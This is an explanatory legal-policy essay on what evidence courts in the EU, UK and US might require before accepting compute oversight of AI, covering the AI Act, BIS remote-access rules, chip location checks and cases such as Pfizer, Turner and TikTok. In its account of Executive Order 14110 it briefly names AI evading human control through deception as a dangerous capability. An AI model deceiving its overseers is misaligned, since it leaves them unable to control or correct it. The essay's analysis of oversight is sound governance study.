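# What Evidence of Dangerous AI Capabilities Could Legally Justify Oversight of Computing Power

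## Compute oversight and the legal idea of necessity

"Compute" is the computing power that trains or runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Compute oversight is any legal duty that lets a government see who uses large amounts of it, where they use it, or for what. Some of these duties require little of a company, such as a notice that it has begun a big project. Others would give officials access to its private data. A government usually has to justify intruding on private business, and much of what it has to show is called "necessity". Necessity is hard to show for AI because officials mostly fear what future systems will do, and nobody can test those systems yet.

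### Compute, training runs and the cloud

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers run enormous amounts of text or other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, and software adjusts the numbers until the model predicts well. Using the trained model to produce answers also takes computing power, and engineers call this inference. One answer needs far less compute than training did, but Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that answering hundreds of millions of users can take several orders of magnitude more compute in total than training.

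Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic. This total is different from the speed of the chips, which they measure in operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Some laws set limits on total operations and others on operations per second. There is no agreed standard for counting the total, so two companies could honestly report different figures for the same model. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, but the European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

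Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, companies that own data centres and sell time on the machines inside. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the dominant providers. A cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, so it is an obvious place for a government to get this information.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to focus oversight on compute rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs are detectable because they use thousands of chips and large amounts of electricity in one place. Chips are physical, so a seller can refuse to supply them, whereas anyone can copy a data file or a finished model. Compute is also easy to measure and report. Finally, the supply chain is narrow, with a handful of firms dominating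 chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits. These reasons don't establish how closely compute tracks danger, and the paper itself warns that small specialised models could do serious harm despite needing little compute.

### Five levels of intrusion

Compute oversight can take very different forms, and evidence that would justify one form may fall well short of justifying another. It helps to sort these forms into five levels.

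1. A company reports that a large training run exists and how large it is. For example, a developer notifies a regulator that its next model will pass a set number of FLOP.
2. A cloud provider identifies its customers. For example, it passes on the name, address and payment details of a foreign firm that has rented several thousand chips.
3. Someone verifies where chips are. For example, a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia answers a signal that shows it is still in or near Malaysia.
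4. A provider hands over usage records, or software classifies customers' workloads automatically. For example, a program labels a job as training or inference from its pattern of chip use, without reading the data.
5. Officials, or a provider acting for them, inspect the code, the data or the model. For example, the provider decrypts a customer's training data to see whether it includes the genomes of dangerous viruses.

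The levels are only roughly in order. A government may learn less about a particular customer from a location check at level 3 than from the name and bank details at level 2. But officials get closer to the content of the work fairly steadily as the levels rise.

The location check at level 3 relies on timing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows the area further, and the check does not reveal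 what the chip was computing.

Level 5 faces a technical obstacle, because all three big cloud providers offer encryption and "confidential computing", which keeps data sealed inside protected hardware even while the chip works on it. Microsoft cannot read the data of a customer who holds its own keys and switches this on, so a government that wants the contents would have to make the provider build a way in. Lu argues that under the US Constitution this could amount to an unreasonable search of the customer and to compelled speech by the provider, while duties to report objective figures, such as processing power used or the length of a run, are probably lawful. Her article is a student Note in a law review, not a court's holding, but her distinction between measuring compute and inspecting content is useful. Level 1 is clearly measurement and Level 5 is clearly inspection. Level 4 is near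 the boundary, and much would depend on what the classifying software can see and who receives its output.

### What existed in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes a level 1 duty. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", and it requires the model's provider to notify the European Commission. The Act also lets the Commission examine such models directly, under separate conditions.

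The United States had a level 1 duty under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023 and revoked by President Trump on 20 January 2025. The order imposed reporting requirements on developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could seriously threaten security or public health. It based these requirements on dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. The order named three: making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more accessible to non-experts, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception.

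On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a level 2 duty, a rule under which American cloud providers would report any foreign customer who trained a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The revocation removed only part of the draft rule's legal basis, since the department had also relied on an order from the first Trump administration. Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025.

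Her main complaint about the draft is the word "capabilities". A provider can count chips and hours without inspecting what a customer runs on them. But to judge whether a customer's model could help with malicious activity (the department's examples ranged from denial-of-service attacks to misinformation), the provider might have to look at the customer's inputs or training data. The draft left the method of judging this to the Commerce Secretary. A duty written at levels 1 and 2 could therefore have pulled providers towards level 5. This problem arose because the draft tried to target the danger itself, as a court would want a rule to do.

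The American measures of late 2026 are instead based on export control, the law that governs which goods and technology may go to which foreign buyers. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but apparently they could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand moved to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres imported the chips and supplied the computing power to customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre gives companies from China, Macau or other countries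 under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip power. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

Twelve million units is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the figure from TechCrunch. This limit applies to computing speed, while the EU's applies to total computation, but one can convert roughly between them. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At that rate, 750 of them would need five months to reach 10^25 FLOP, or about a year at the efficiency of real training runs.

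In practice the rule creates a level 2 duty. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. A data centre that won't answer is a red flag, which the exporter must resolve before shipping. One exception depends on what the chips are used for. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that no licence is needed if the data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", the software that ranks products or posts, and the exporter reports the arrangement. Using this exception requires somebody to know what the customer runs, but that falls well short of a standing duty to monitor workloads, which neither the EU's 10^25 presumption nor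 the BIS rule contains.

Level 3 was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act, cleared with it, has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms. Nvidia had meanwhile announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American inspectors where the chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the software covered more than 100,000 chips by then. Because Nvidia imposes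 this requirement as a condition of doing business, no government has had to justify it.

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop foreign companies from evading existing export restrictions by using chips remotely in data centres outside the restricted countries. To support that purpose, the agency needs to show that companies evaded the restrictions, which it can do with import figures and rental contracts. It does not have to establish what any particular model can do, so these measures do not prove that the United States has accepted the case for oversight based on dangerous capabilities. The main legal doubt is about the agency's statutory power, which better evidence about AI models would not resolve. WilmerHale questions whether that power covers everything in the rule, because BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations and had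 urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act that never became law.

### The necessity standard

Compute oversight is harder for a government to justify when its reason is what models can do. To meet the necessity standard, the government must show that the danger is real, that the measure helps against it, and that no milder measure would work as well. EU law tests the measure itself for proportionality. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) breaks this test into three conditions, which are that the measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. The paper is about the tests that the AI Act requires developers to run on their models, but the principle binds EU measures generally.

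The measure must contribute to a legitimate aim, at least to some minimum degree, and do so consistently. A duty to report large training runs would do poorly on this test if the feared model could be trained in a small one.

Necessity in the strict sense is one step within the larger showing. A measure fails this step only if a less restrictive measure would be equally effective. For example, decrypting the training data fails if a notice of the training run's size gives the regulator all the information it can act on. But if developers can easily under-report the size, the notice is no longer equally effective, and the government may have an argument for obtaining customer records.

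Even a measure that helps and has no equally effective milder alternative can impose an excessive burden. According to Mougán and colleagues, the burden must not *clearly* outweigh the benefit, which leaves the government some room. Regulators also get some discretion on all three conditions when their assessment is complex, rests on evidence, and a court could not do better in hindsight. Lawyers call a court's willingness to accept such a judgment deference.

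Officials and companies can both argue badly if they confuse the strict step with the whole standard. Officials may prove that inspecting data is the only way to detect a certain kind of model and think they have made their case, but they must still show that someone is likely to build such a model and that the intrusion is justified. A company may think it has defeated the measure by pointing to a milder alternative, even if that alternative would miss half the cases.

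Suppose a regulator expects somebody to train a model with ten times the compute of any before it. Pistillo and colleagues cite figures showing that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. The regulator thinks the new model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, so she orders cloud providers to identify every customer who rents enough chips to train such a model. A provider sues and says that the danger is imaginary.

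To show that the order helps, she has to persuade a judge that the model will have this ability, that its developer will train it on rented chips, and that knowing the customer's name will let her do something useful. To rule out a milder measure, she has to explain why anonymous reports of run sizes wouldn't be enough. To justify the burden, she has to weigh what the order imposes on customers today against a harm she can only estimate. Her evidence is indirect and consists of tests of existing models, trend lines, incidents, and expert opinions. If she waits until the model exists, somebody can test it directly, but the training run will be over, and if the developer has released the model for download, nobody can recall the copies.

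Compute is an appealing target for oversight partly because it can be estimated before training starts, when nobody can yet measure what the model will do. Sastry and colleagues think that governing compute can play an important part in governing AI, but they recommend controls of this kind only for risks that justify acting in advance. The provider disputes that this risk justifies it, and the judge will have to decide the question on evidence about other models.

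## What courts require before they accept a predicted harm

How much evidence a regulator needs to make cloud providers identify their customers depends on which test the court applies. The test depends on the legal system, whether a legislature or an agency made the rule, and what right the rule intrudes on. Some tests require only a reasonable forecast, while under others the government loses if the studies conflict. The leading cases concern deportation, animal feed, DNA samples, cable television, TikTok, video games, benzene and nuclear waste. None is about compute, so lawyers on both sides have to argue by analogy.

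### Proving past acts and judging future danger

The clearest guidance on how to treat a predicted harm comes from *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), a deportation case decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Shafiq Ur Rehman was a Pakistani citizen who worked as a minister of religion in Oldham. In 1998 the Home Secretary refused him permission to stay and decided to deport him because confidential sources had linked him to an Islamist terrorist organisation. The Security Service thought he was unlikely to commit violence in Britain but believed he was supporting terrorism in the Indian subcontinent.

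Rehman appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that can hear secret evidence. The commission considered separately whether he had recruited British Muslims for militant training, raised money for the group's fighters, knowingly sponsored people for training camps, or produced a group of returned trainees who endangered the country. It required proof "to a high civil balance of probabilities", found that the government had proved none of the allegations, and ruled for Rehman.

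The Law Lords held that the commission had used the wrong method. Lord Slynn accepted that a minister who relies on specific past acts must prove them to the civil standard, meaning that they more likely than not happened. But the minister also has to judge whether the person is dangerous, which Lord Slynn described as going beyond finding facts. In making that judgment, the minister may consider everything he knows, including evidence that doesn't prove any single act. He needs enough material to conclude, reasonably and proportionately, that there is a "real possibility" of harm. Lord Steyn added the practical objection that Rehman's argument would have prevented a minister from deporting someone he had good grounds for thinking might be a real threat. The House sent the case back so that the commission could decide by the right method whether Rehman was dangerous.

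Suppose the regulator tells the judge that untrained volunteers grew a virus in a laboratory with the help of an existing model, and that a model trained with ten times the compute will help people make a more dangerous virus. She has to prove that the experiment happened as she describes. Her claim about the next model is an assessment, which only has to be reasonable, but it rests on the experiment. If the volunteers would have done just as well with a search engine, she has no basis for extrapolating, and the judge's deference to her assessment won't help her.

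*Rehman* is a weaker guide to how much danger a government must show before it burdens a business. Lord Steyn adopted a Court of Appeal passage stressing that Rehman was subject to immigration control and was not in the same position as a British citizen. Immigration control does not apply to a British cloud company. Even in Rehman's case, Lord Slynn wanted the minister to weigh the danger against the possible injustice to the person being deported.

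### A real risk without conclusive proof

EU courts reason in a similar way when they apply the precautionary principle, which allows public authorities to act against a serious possible harm before scientists have established it. The leading example is the Court of First Instance's *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). For years, farmers had given animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster on less food. Scientists worried that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would pass to people, leaving doctors without drugs they needed. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the ban.

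Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the evidence was mixed. The Danish Veterinary Laboratory had reported that virginiamycin could make bacteria resistant to the streptogramin family of antibiotics, and that this resistance could reach humans, but conceded there was no acute threat because Danish doctors weren't yet using streptogramins. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said that nobody could make a full risk assessment without figures on how much resistance came from livestock. About a week later, Denmark submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer, but the committee dismissed it as adding nothing new.

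The court upheld the ban. It held that the institutions did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious its effects would be. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody had scientifically verified, and they could not aim for "zero risk", according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). They first had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. If the assessment gave sufficient indications of a risk, they could make the political decision about how much risk society should accept. The court would interfere with that decision only if they had made a manifest error.

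The court found the evidence sufficient. It cited three scientific studies that supported a link between the additives and antibiotic resistance in people. Doctors had observed such resistance worldwide, and it is almost irreversible once it has spread. In 1997 and 1998, the World Health Organization and other specialist bodies had recommended that farmers stop the practice, either immediately or gradually. Pfizer replied that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace the old ones, and that these infections threatened only patients with weak immune systems. The court rejected these arguments because the institutions could choose to keep as many antibiotics effective as possible and to protect the most vulnerable patients. Pfizer also wanted the institutions to wait for more research, but the court answered that precaution would be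 pointless if authorities had to wait for the harm to happen.

The Council won although its scientific committee had not supported a ban. The court treated the committee as an adviser, since scientists have no political responsibility for the decision. The institutions could depart from the committee's opinion only if they examined all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially, including the committee's reasoning, and gave specific reasons of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. The Council had relied mainly on points that the committee itself had analysed.

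The court was also strict about what counts as scientific advice. The committee's one-line dismissal of the rat study did not qualify because it gave no reasons. Nor did a review of the study by a standing committee of national representatives, because that body was not independent and did not publish its analysis. The court excused the Council only because the institutions already knew enough from other material to take the study into account. An official who relies on an unpublished government assessment of AI models could therefore have it rejected as scientific advice.

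In the companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the institutions had banned the antibiotic bacitracin zinc without asking the committee about that particular drug. The Court of First Instance accepted this because the institutions had good information about related antibiotics. The ruling helps a regulator who has tested today's models and wants to act on the next one. But the Council could point to research that put the drug in a class with a high risk of transferring resistance. Two models trained with the same compute don't necessarily share a dangerous ability, so the regulator would also have to show that models trained with that much compute tend to have it.

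Pfizer and Alpharma had also asked for the ban to be suspended while their cases were pending. The court's president refused in 1999, and the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in a press release that the risk could not be ruled out and that the consequences for public health would be very serious. That standard is easier for a government to meet than the one that applies at the end of the case. Pfizer waited more than three and a half years for its judgment. A cloud provider that challenges an EU compute rule may therefore have to comply with it for years before its case is decided.

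It is hard to say how much evidence lifts a risk out of the "purely hypothetical" category. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined 15 pieces of EU legislation and judicial decisions and found that lawmakers applied the principle inconsistently, while courts more often required plausible evidence of a potential hazard. It also notes that the principle began in environmental law and spread to public health and consumer safety. That history makes *Pfizer* a natural precedent for the fear that a model will help someone make a virus, but a less obvious one for the fear of a cyber attack on a bank.

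### "Relevant and sufficient" reasons

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the EU's member states and the United Kingdom. Article 8 protects private life, home and correspondence, and Article 10 protects expression. A state may interfere with these rights if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights explained in *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) that, to meet this last condition, the state must show a "pressing social need" and give reasons that are "relevant and sufficient". A reason can be relevant without being sufficient. For example, criminals' use of computers is relevant to a rule about identifying cloud customers, but it would not be sufficient to justify decrypting everyone's data.

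In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), official figures were not enough to justify the police's retention of personal data. Police in England and Wales were indefinitely keeping the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of people who had been arrested but not convicted. The government produced statistics on thousands of matches between retained profiles and crime scenes, but the court observed that these did not include how many convictions had depended on keeping unconvicted people's samples. It accepted that the database had helped to some extent, but found that indiscriminate, indefinite retention violated Article 8. It added that a state claiming a pioneering role in a new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance.

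A compute regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose she reports that providers identified 4,000 customers and that 30 of them were training very large models. A court could conclude from this that the rule finds large training runs, but not that any of those models was dangerous or that knowing the customer's name made a difference.

Companies can invoke Article 8 too, but the Strasbourg court gives states more room when the interference affects a business. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013), the Norwegian tax authorities demanded a copy of all the data on a server that several companies shared. The court found no violation, partly because of safeguards against abuse. The case involved actual data, so it is closer to level 5 than to level 1. Norway won without predicting any catastrophe, so access to business data can be necessary even for an ordinary tax audit. But tax auditors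 look for known kinds of information about a known taxpayer, and a general duty to open customers' training data would need its own justification.

Courts give a state more freedom when national security is at stake, but they still review its decisions. Lord Steyn wrote in *Rehman* that judges must give great weight to the executive's views but may still have to decide whether an interference is necessary in a democratic society. He cited *Tinnelly & Sons v United Kingdom* (1998), in which ministers had issued security certificates that prevented a court from deciding discrimination complaints. The Strasbourg court held that the executive's word alone could not replace a judicial decision. A government that relies on secret evidence about AI models should expect to show it to an independent tribunal, even if the affected company never sees it.

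### Predictions under the US Constitution

In the United States, the government may need no evidence. If an Act of Congress burdens no fundamental right and doesn't discriminate on a suspect ground such as race, courts ask only whether it has a conceivable rational basis. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that this basis can be rational speculation without empirical support. A law that only required companies to notify officials of large training runs might be judged by this standard, unless a court accepted that it was a search or compelled speech. The more demanding tests below matter once a company shows that the rule burdens speech.

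*Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* reached the Supreme Court twice. Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast channels because it expected that the companies would otherwise drop them and damage free television. The companies argued this violated their freedom of speech. In 1994 the Court held that the law did not target any particular message, so it applied "intermediate scrutiny". Under this test, a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

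Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices on the evidence, said that the harms had to be "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law had to reduce them materially. He also said that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions, because legislators often have to act before complete empirical support is available. But he found the evidence too thin, since nobody had shown, for example, that broadcasters had gone bankrupt or lost serious revenue because cable companies had dropped them. The Court sent the case back, and the parties spent 18 months assembling tens of thousands of pages of evidence.

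When the case returned in 1997, the government won by five votes to four. The evidence included a 1988 survey in which 280 of 912 broadcast stations reported that cable systems had dropped or refused to carry them. The majority found that Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, without deciding whether Congress had been right about the future of television. The result is relevant to a case about AI because the government's prediction had hardly changed since the first round. It won the second time because it had documented what was already happening to broadcasters.

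The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025) applied this approach to a national-security forecast. Congress had prohibited American companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The government feared that China would obtain the personal data of 170 million American users and use it for blackmail and espionage. TikTok argued that this was unlikely because China had better ways of collecting intelligence. The Court accepted the government's conclusion because it was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and did not require proof that China had ever obtained the data through ByteDance.

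Much of that evidence concerned the present. TikTok collected users' precise locations, private messages and contact lists. Chinese law required ByteDance to cooperate with the state's intelligence work. China had spent years accumulating data on Americans for intelligence, and ByteDance had declined to stop sending user data to China to train its algorithm. The only missing step was a Chinese demand for the data. The Court relied only on the public evidence, not on the classified material the government had filed. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, thought that using secret evidence in court raised obvious constitutional problems.

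Commentary in the ABA Journal connects the Court's deference to the national-security context, which did help the government. But the Court's main authority for deferring to predictions was *Turner*, a case about television, so a compute law might get some deference even if Congress justified it by public health rather than national security. However, the justices decided *TikTok* within a week of hearing argument and stressed that their ruling was narrow, writing that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

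American intermediate scrutiny also gives governments more freedom than EU law does to reject milder alternatives. TikTok proposed disclosure requirements and restrictions on data sharing, but the U.S. Supreme Court answered that the government did not have to choose the least restrictive option, only one that was not substantially broader than necessary. Under the EU's strict necessity step, the ban would have failed if an alternative had protected the data equally well and restricted TikTok less.

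A law is much harder to defend if it targets speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to children. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, but argued that *Turner* allowed its legislature to predict such a link from competing psychological studies.

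The Court rejected this. Most of the studies showed correlation, not causation, and the effects were tiny, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that California bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Justice Breyer dissented because he thought the studies gave the legislature enough support and judges should defer to it on the dispute.

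A rule that counts chips or FLOP is unlikely to face strict scrutiny, because it applies regardless of what the customer's model produces. But the draft American rule of 2024 listed misinformation among the malicious uses that might bring a customer within its scope. If a reporting duty depended on whether a model could write false political claims, opponents would have a strong argument for strict scrutiny. If a court agreed, the government would need much better studies than it would to defend a rule about chips.

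### Predictions by American agencies

Agencies must satisfy both the Constitution and the statutes that give them their powers. In the *Benzene* case (*Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, 1980), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little direct evidence about the effects of exposures at or below 10 parts per million, and it assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens wrote for a plurality that the statute required OSHA to find a significant risk before it acted.

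Stevens wrote that if one drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly could not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He did not require certainty or precise figures, and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. But OSHA had to show that the old limit more likely than not left a significant risk. It later did the calculations and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

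These odds are difficult to apply to AI because they describe the risk to one exposed person. Suppose officials believe that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone will use a model to cause an epidemic that kills a million people. In a country of 300 million, each person's annual risk from this is about one in 300,000:

(1/1,000) × (1,000,000/300,000,000) = 1/300,000

That is 300 times lower than the odds Stevens thought might be significant and more than 3,000 times higher than the odds he dismissed. But the expected number of deaths is still 1,000 a year. *Benzene* doesn't settle whether the individual risk or the total matters, so a court would have to decide. Officials also have nothing like the leukaemia data from which to calculate the one-in-a-thousand figure.

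*Benzene* interprets one workplace-safety statute, so it doesn't govern every agency. It would be directly relevant if Congress allowed an agency to require compute reporting only where it found a "significant risk". If Congress simply required the agency to collect information about large training runs, the agency would not need to make that finding.

When a statute does leave a prediction to an agency, courts can be very deferential. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody could test this assumption because no permanent store had been built. Justice O'Connor wrote that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its area of expertise, "at the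 frontiers of science". The commission had admitted the uncertainty, explained its choice, and used the assumption for a limited purpose.

In *Baltimore Gas*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was predicting safety, and environmental groups thought it was taking a dangerous risk. An administration that studied advanced AI and concluded that compute oversight was unnecessary could therefore also rely on the case. The deference also depends on expertise. An agency that had only just hired its first AI specialists would have a weaker claim to deference than the Commission, which had worked on reactors for years.

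Neither case helps much in challenging the rule that BIS issued in November 2026, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control functions from the general statute under which courts review agency decisions. Companies can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but they generally can't ask a court to set aside the rule on the ground that BIS reasoned badly from its evidence.

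### How far the distinction carries

Courts in the EU and the United States draw a distinction similar to the British one between proving facts and evaluating future danger. In *Pfizer*, the EU institutions needed real scientific evidence about bacteria but could decide what level of risk was acceptable. Justice O'Connor contrasted predictions with simple findings of fact. In *TikTok*, the government could document ByteDance's legal obligations but had to estimate what China would do with them. In each case, the judges gave the government more freedom in predicting harm than in establishing the facts behind the prediction.

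The distinction does not hold in *Benzene* and *Brown*. OSHA was concerned with future cancers, yet the *Benzene* plurality made it prove that a significant risk was more likely than not. Lord Slynn had thought this kind of probability irrelevant to Rehman's deportation. In *Brown*, California presented its claim about video games as a prediction, and the Court still refused to defer to it. So a government can't obtain deference simply by calling its claim a forecast, because the statute or the right at stake may require proof of the risk itself.

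Some claims are about cause and effect in general, rather than about one past event or what someone will do, and researchers can test them now. "Violent games make children aggressive" is one such claim, and "This model helps untrained people make a virus" is similar. Justice Kennedy defended deference on the ground that complete evidence may be unavailable when legislators have to act. That argument is persuasive when a model doesn't exist yet, but much less so when officials could have tested the model last month and didn't.

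The regulator should separate three kinds of claim before she goes to court. She should be ready to prove facts, such as what an existing model did in an experiment. She can collect evidence on whether more compute tends to improve the same ability. Courts will defer to her most on forecasts, such as what developers and attackers will do next year. The table shows how much evidence she needs under each test.

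| Test | When it applies to compute oversight | What the government must show | Who loses if the evidence is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU precautionary principle, *Pfizer* | An EU measure against a serious but uncertain harm, most clearly one to public health | A risk with real scientific support, assessed as thoroughly as possible | Usually the company, if the assessment was sound. The EU institution loses if the risk is "purely hypothetical" |
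| European Convention, *Handyside* and *Marper* | A measure by a Convention state that interferes with private life, correspondence or expression | A pressing social need, relevant and sufficient reasons, and a proportionate measure | Often the state, but it has more room on business data and national security |
| UK evaluation of danger, *Rehman* | A British decision based on a future threat to national security | Proof of the specific past acts it relies on, and a reasonable basis for a "real possibility" of harm | The government on past acts, usually the company on future danger |
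| US rational basis, *Beach* | An Act of Congress that burdens no fundamental right | A conceivable rational reason, with no need for evidence | The company |
| US intermediate scrutiny, *Turner* and *TikTok* | A law that burdens speech without targeting its content | An important interest, a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, and a measure not substantially broader than necessary | Usually the company, once the government has substantial evidence |
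| US strict scrutiny, *Brown* | A law that targets what a model or its user expresses | A compelling interest, an actual problem, and a narrowly drawn law | The government |
| US significant risk, *Benzene* | An agency rule under a statute that requires such a finding | That a significant risk is more likely than not | The agency, though it may make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support |
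| US review of agency predictions, *Baltimore Gas* | An agency forecast within its expertise, where the general review statute applies | That it considered the relevant factors, admitted the uncertainty and explained its choice | The challenger, whether the agency predicted danger or safety |

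## The evidence thresholds written into AI laws and orders

Some AI laws state what officials must know or suspect before using a particular power, which gives judges more guidance than analogies with antibiotics and cable television. Others require no evidence about the individual model and apply to every model above a certain size, because the legislature has already decided that size is a sufficient reason.

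### The European Union: from suspicion to withdrawal

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, judging by criteria such as training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model can therefore qualify because it is powerful or widely used, without evidence that it would help anyone cause harm.

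A developer whose model is over the limit can argue under Article 52 that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but has to substantiate this. By contrast, the regulator who wants to identify cloud customers has to persuade a judge that a danger exists.

Article 90 is the first provision in which suspicion of a particular danger matters. It lets the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, send the Commission a "qualified alert". *Article 90*, in the official text published by the European Commission, requires the panel to have "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level", and to describe the facts and give its reasons. A general worry that models are getting better at chemistry would probably not be enough. If the experts found that one model reliably corrects a mistake that usually stops amateurs from making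 a toxin, they could point to a specific model and ability without proving that anyone had misused it. The panel can also send an alert merely because it suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, for example because the developer has under-reported its training compute.

Experts need to know something about a model before they can form a reasoned suspicion about it. A recital to the Act (reprinted in SpringLex, 2024) therefore provides for the panel to ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a developer.

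After an alert, the Commission may investigate but does not have to. Its most intrusive investigative power is in Article 92, which lets its AI Office evaluate a model directly. The Office can do this if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if it wants to investigate the systemic risks of a model in that class. An alert is a typical reason to investigate but is not required. The Office can request access to the model through a programming interface, and even its source code. That is a level 5 intrusion, yet the Office doesn't have to show beforehand that the model is dangerous. It does have to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and it must act proportionately.

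The European Commission's *Article 93* has the strictest wording. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk if an Article 92 evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern". The developer can settle the matter by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

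A "substantiated" concern requires more than a reason to suspect, and it has to come from an evaluation of the model in question, so a trend line or a survey of experts would not be enough. The Commission therefore can't use this provision against a model that nobody has trained yet.

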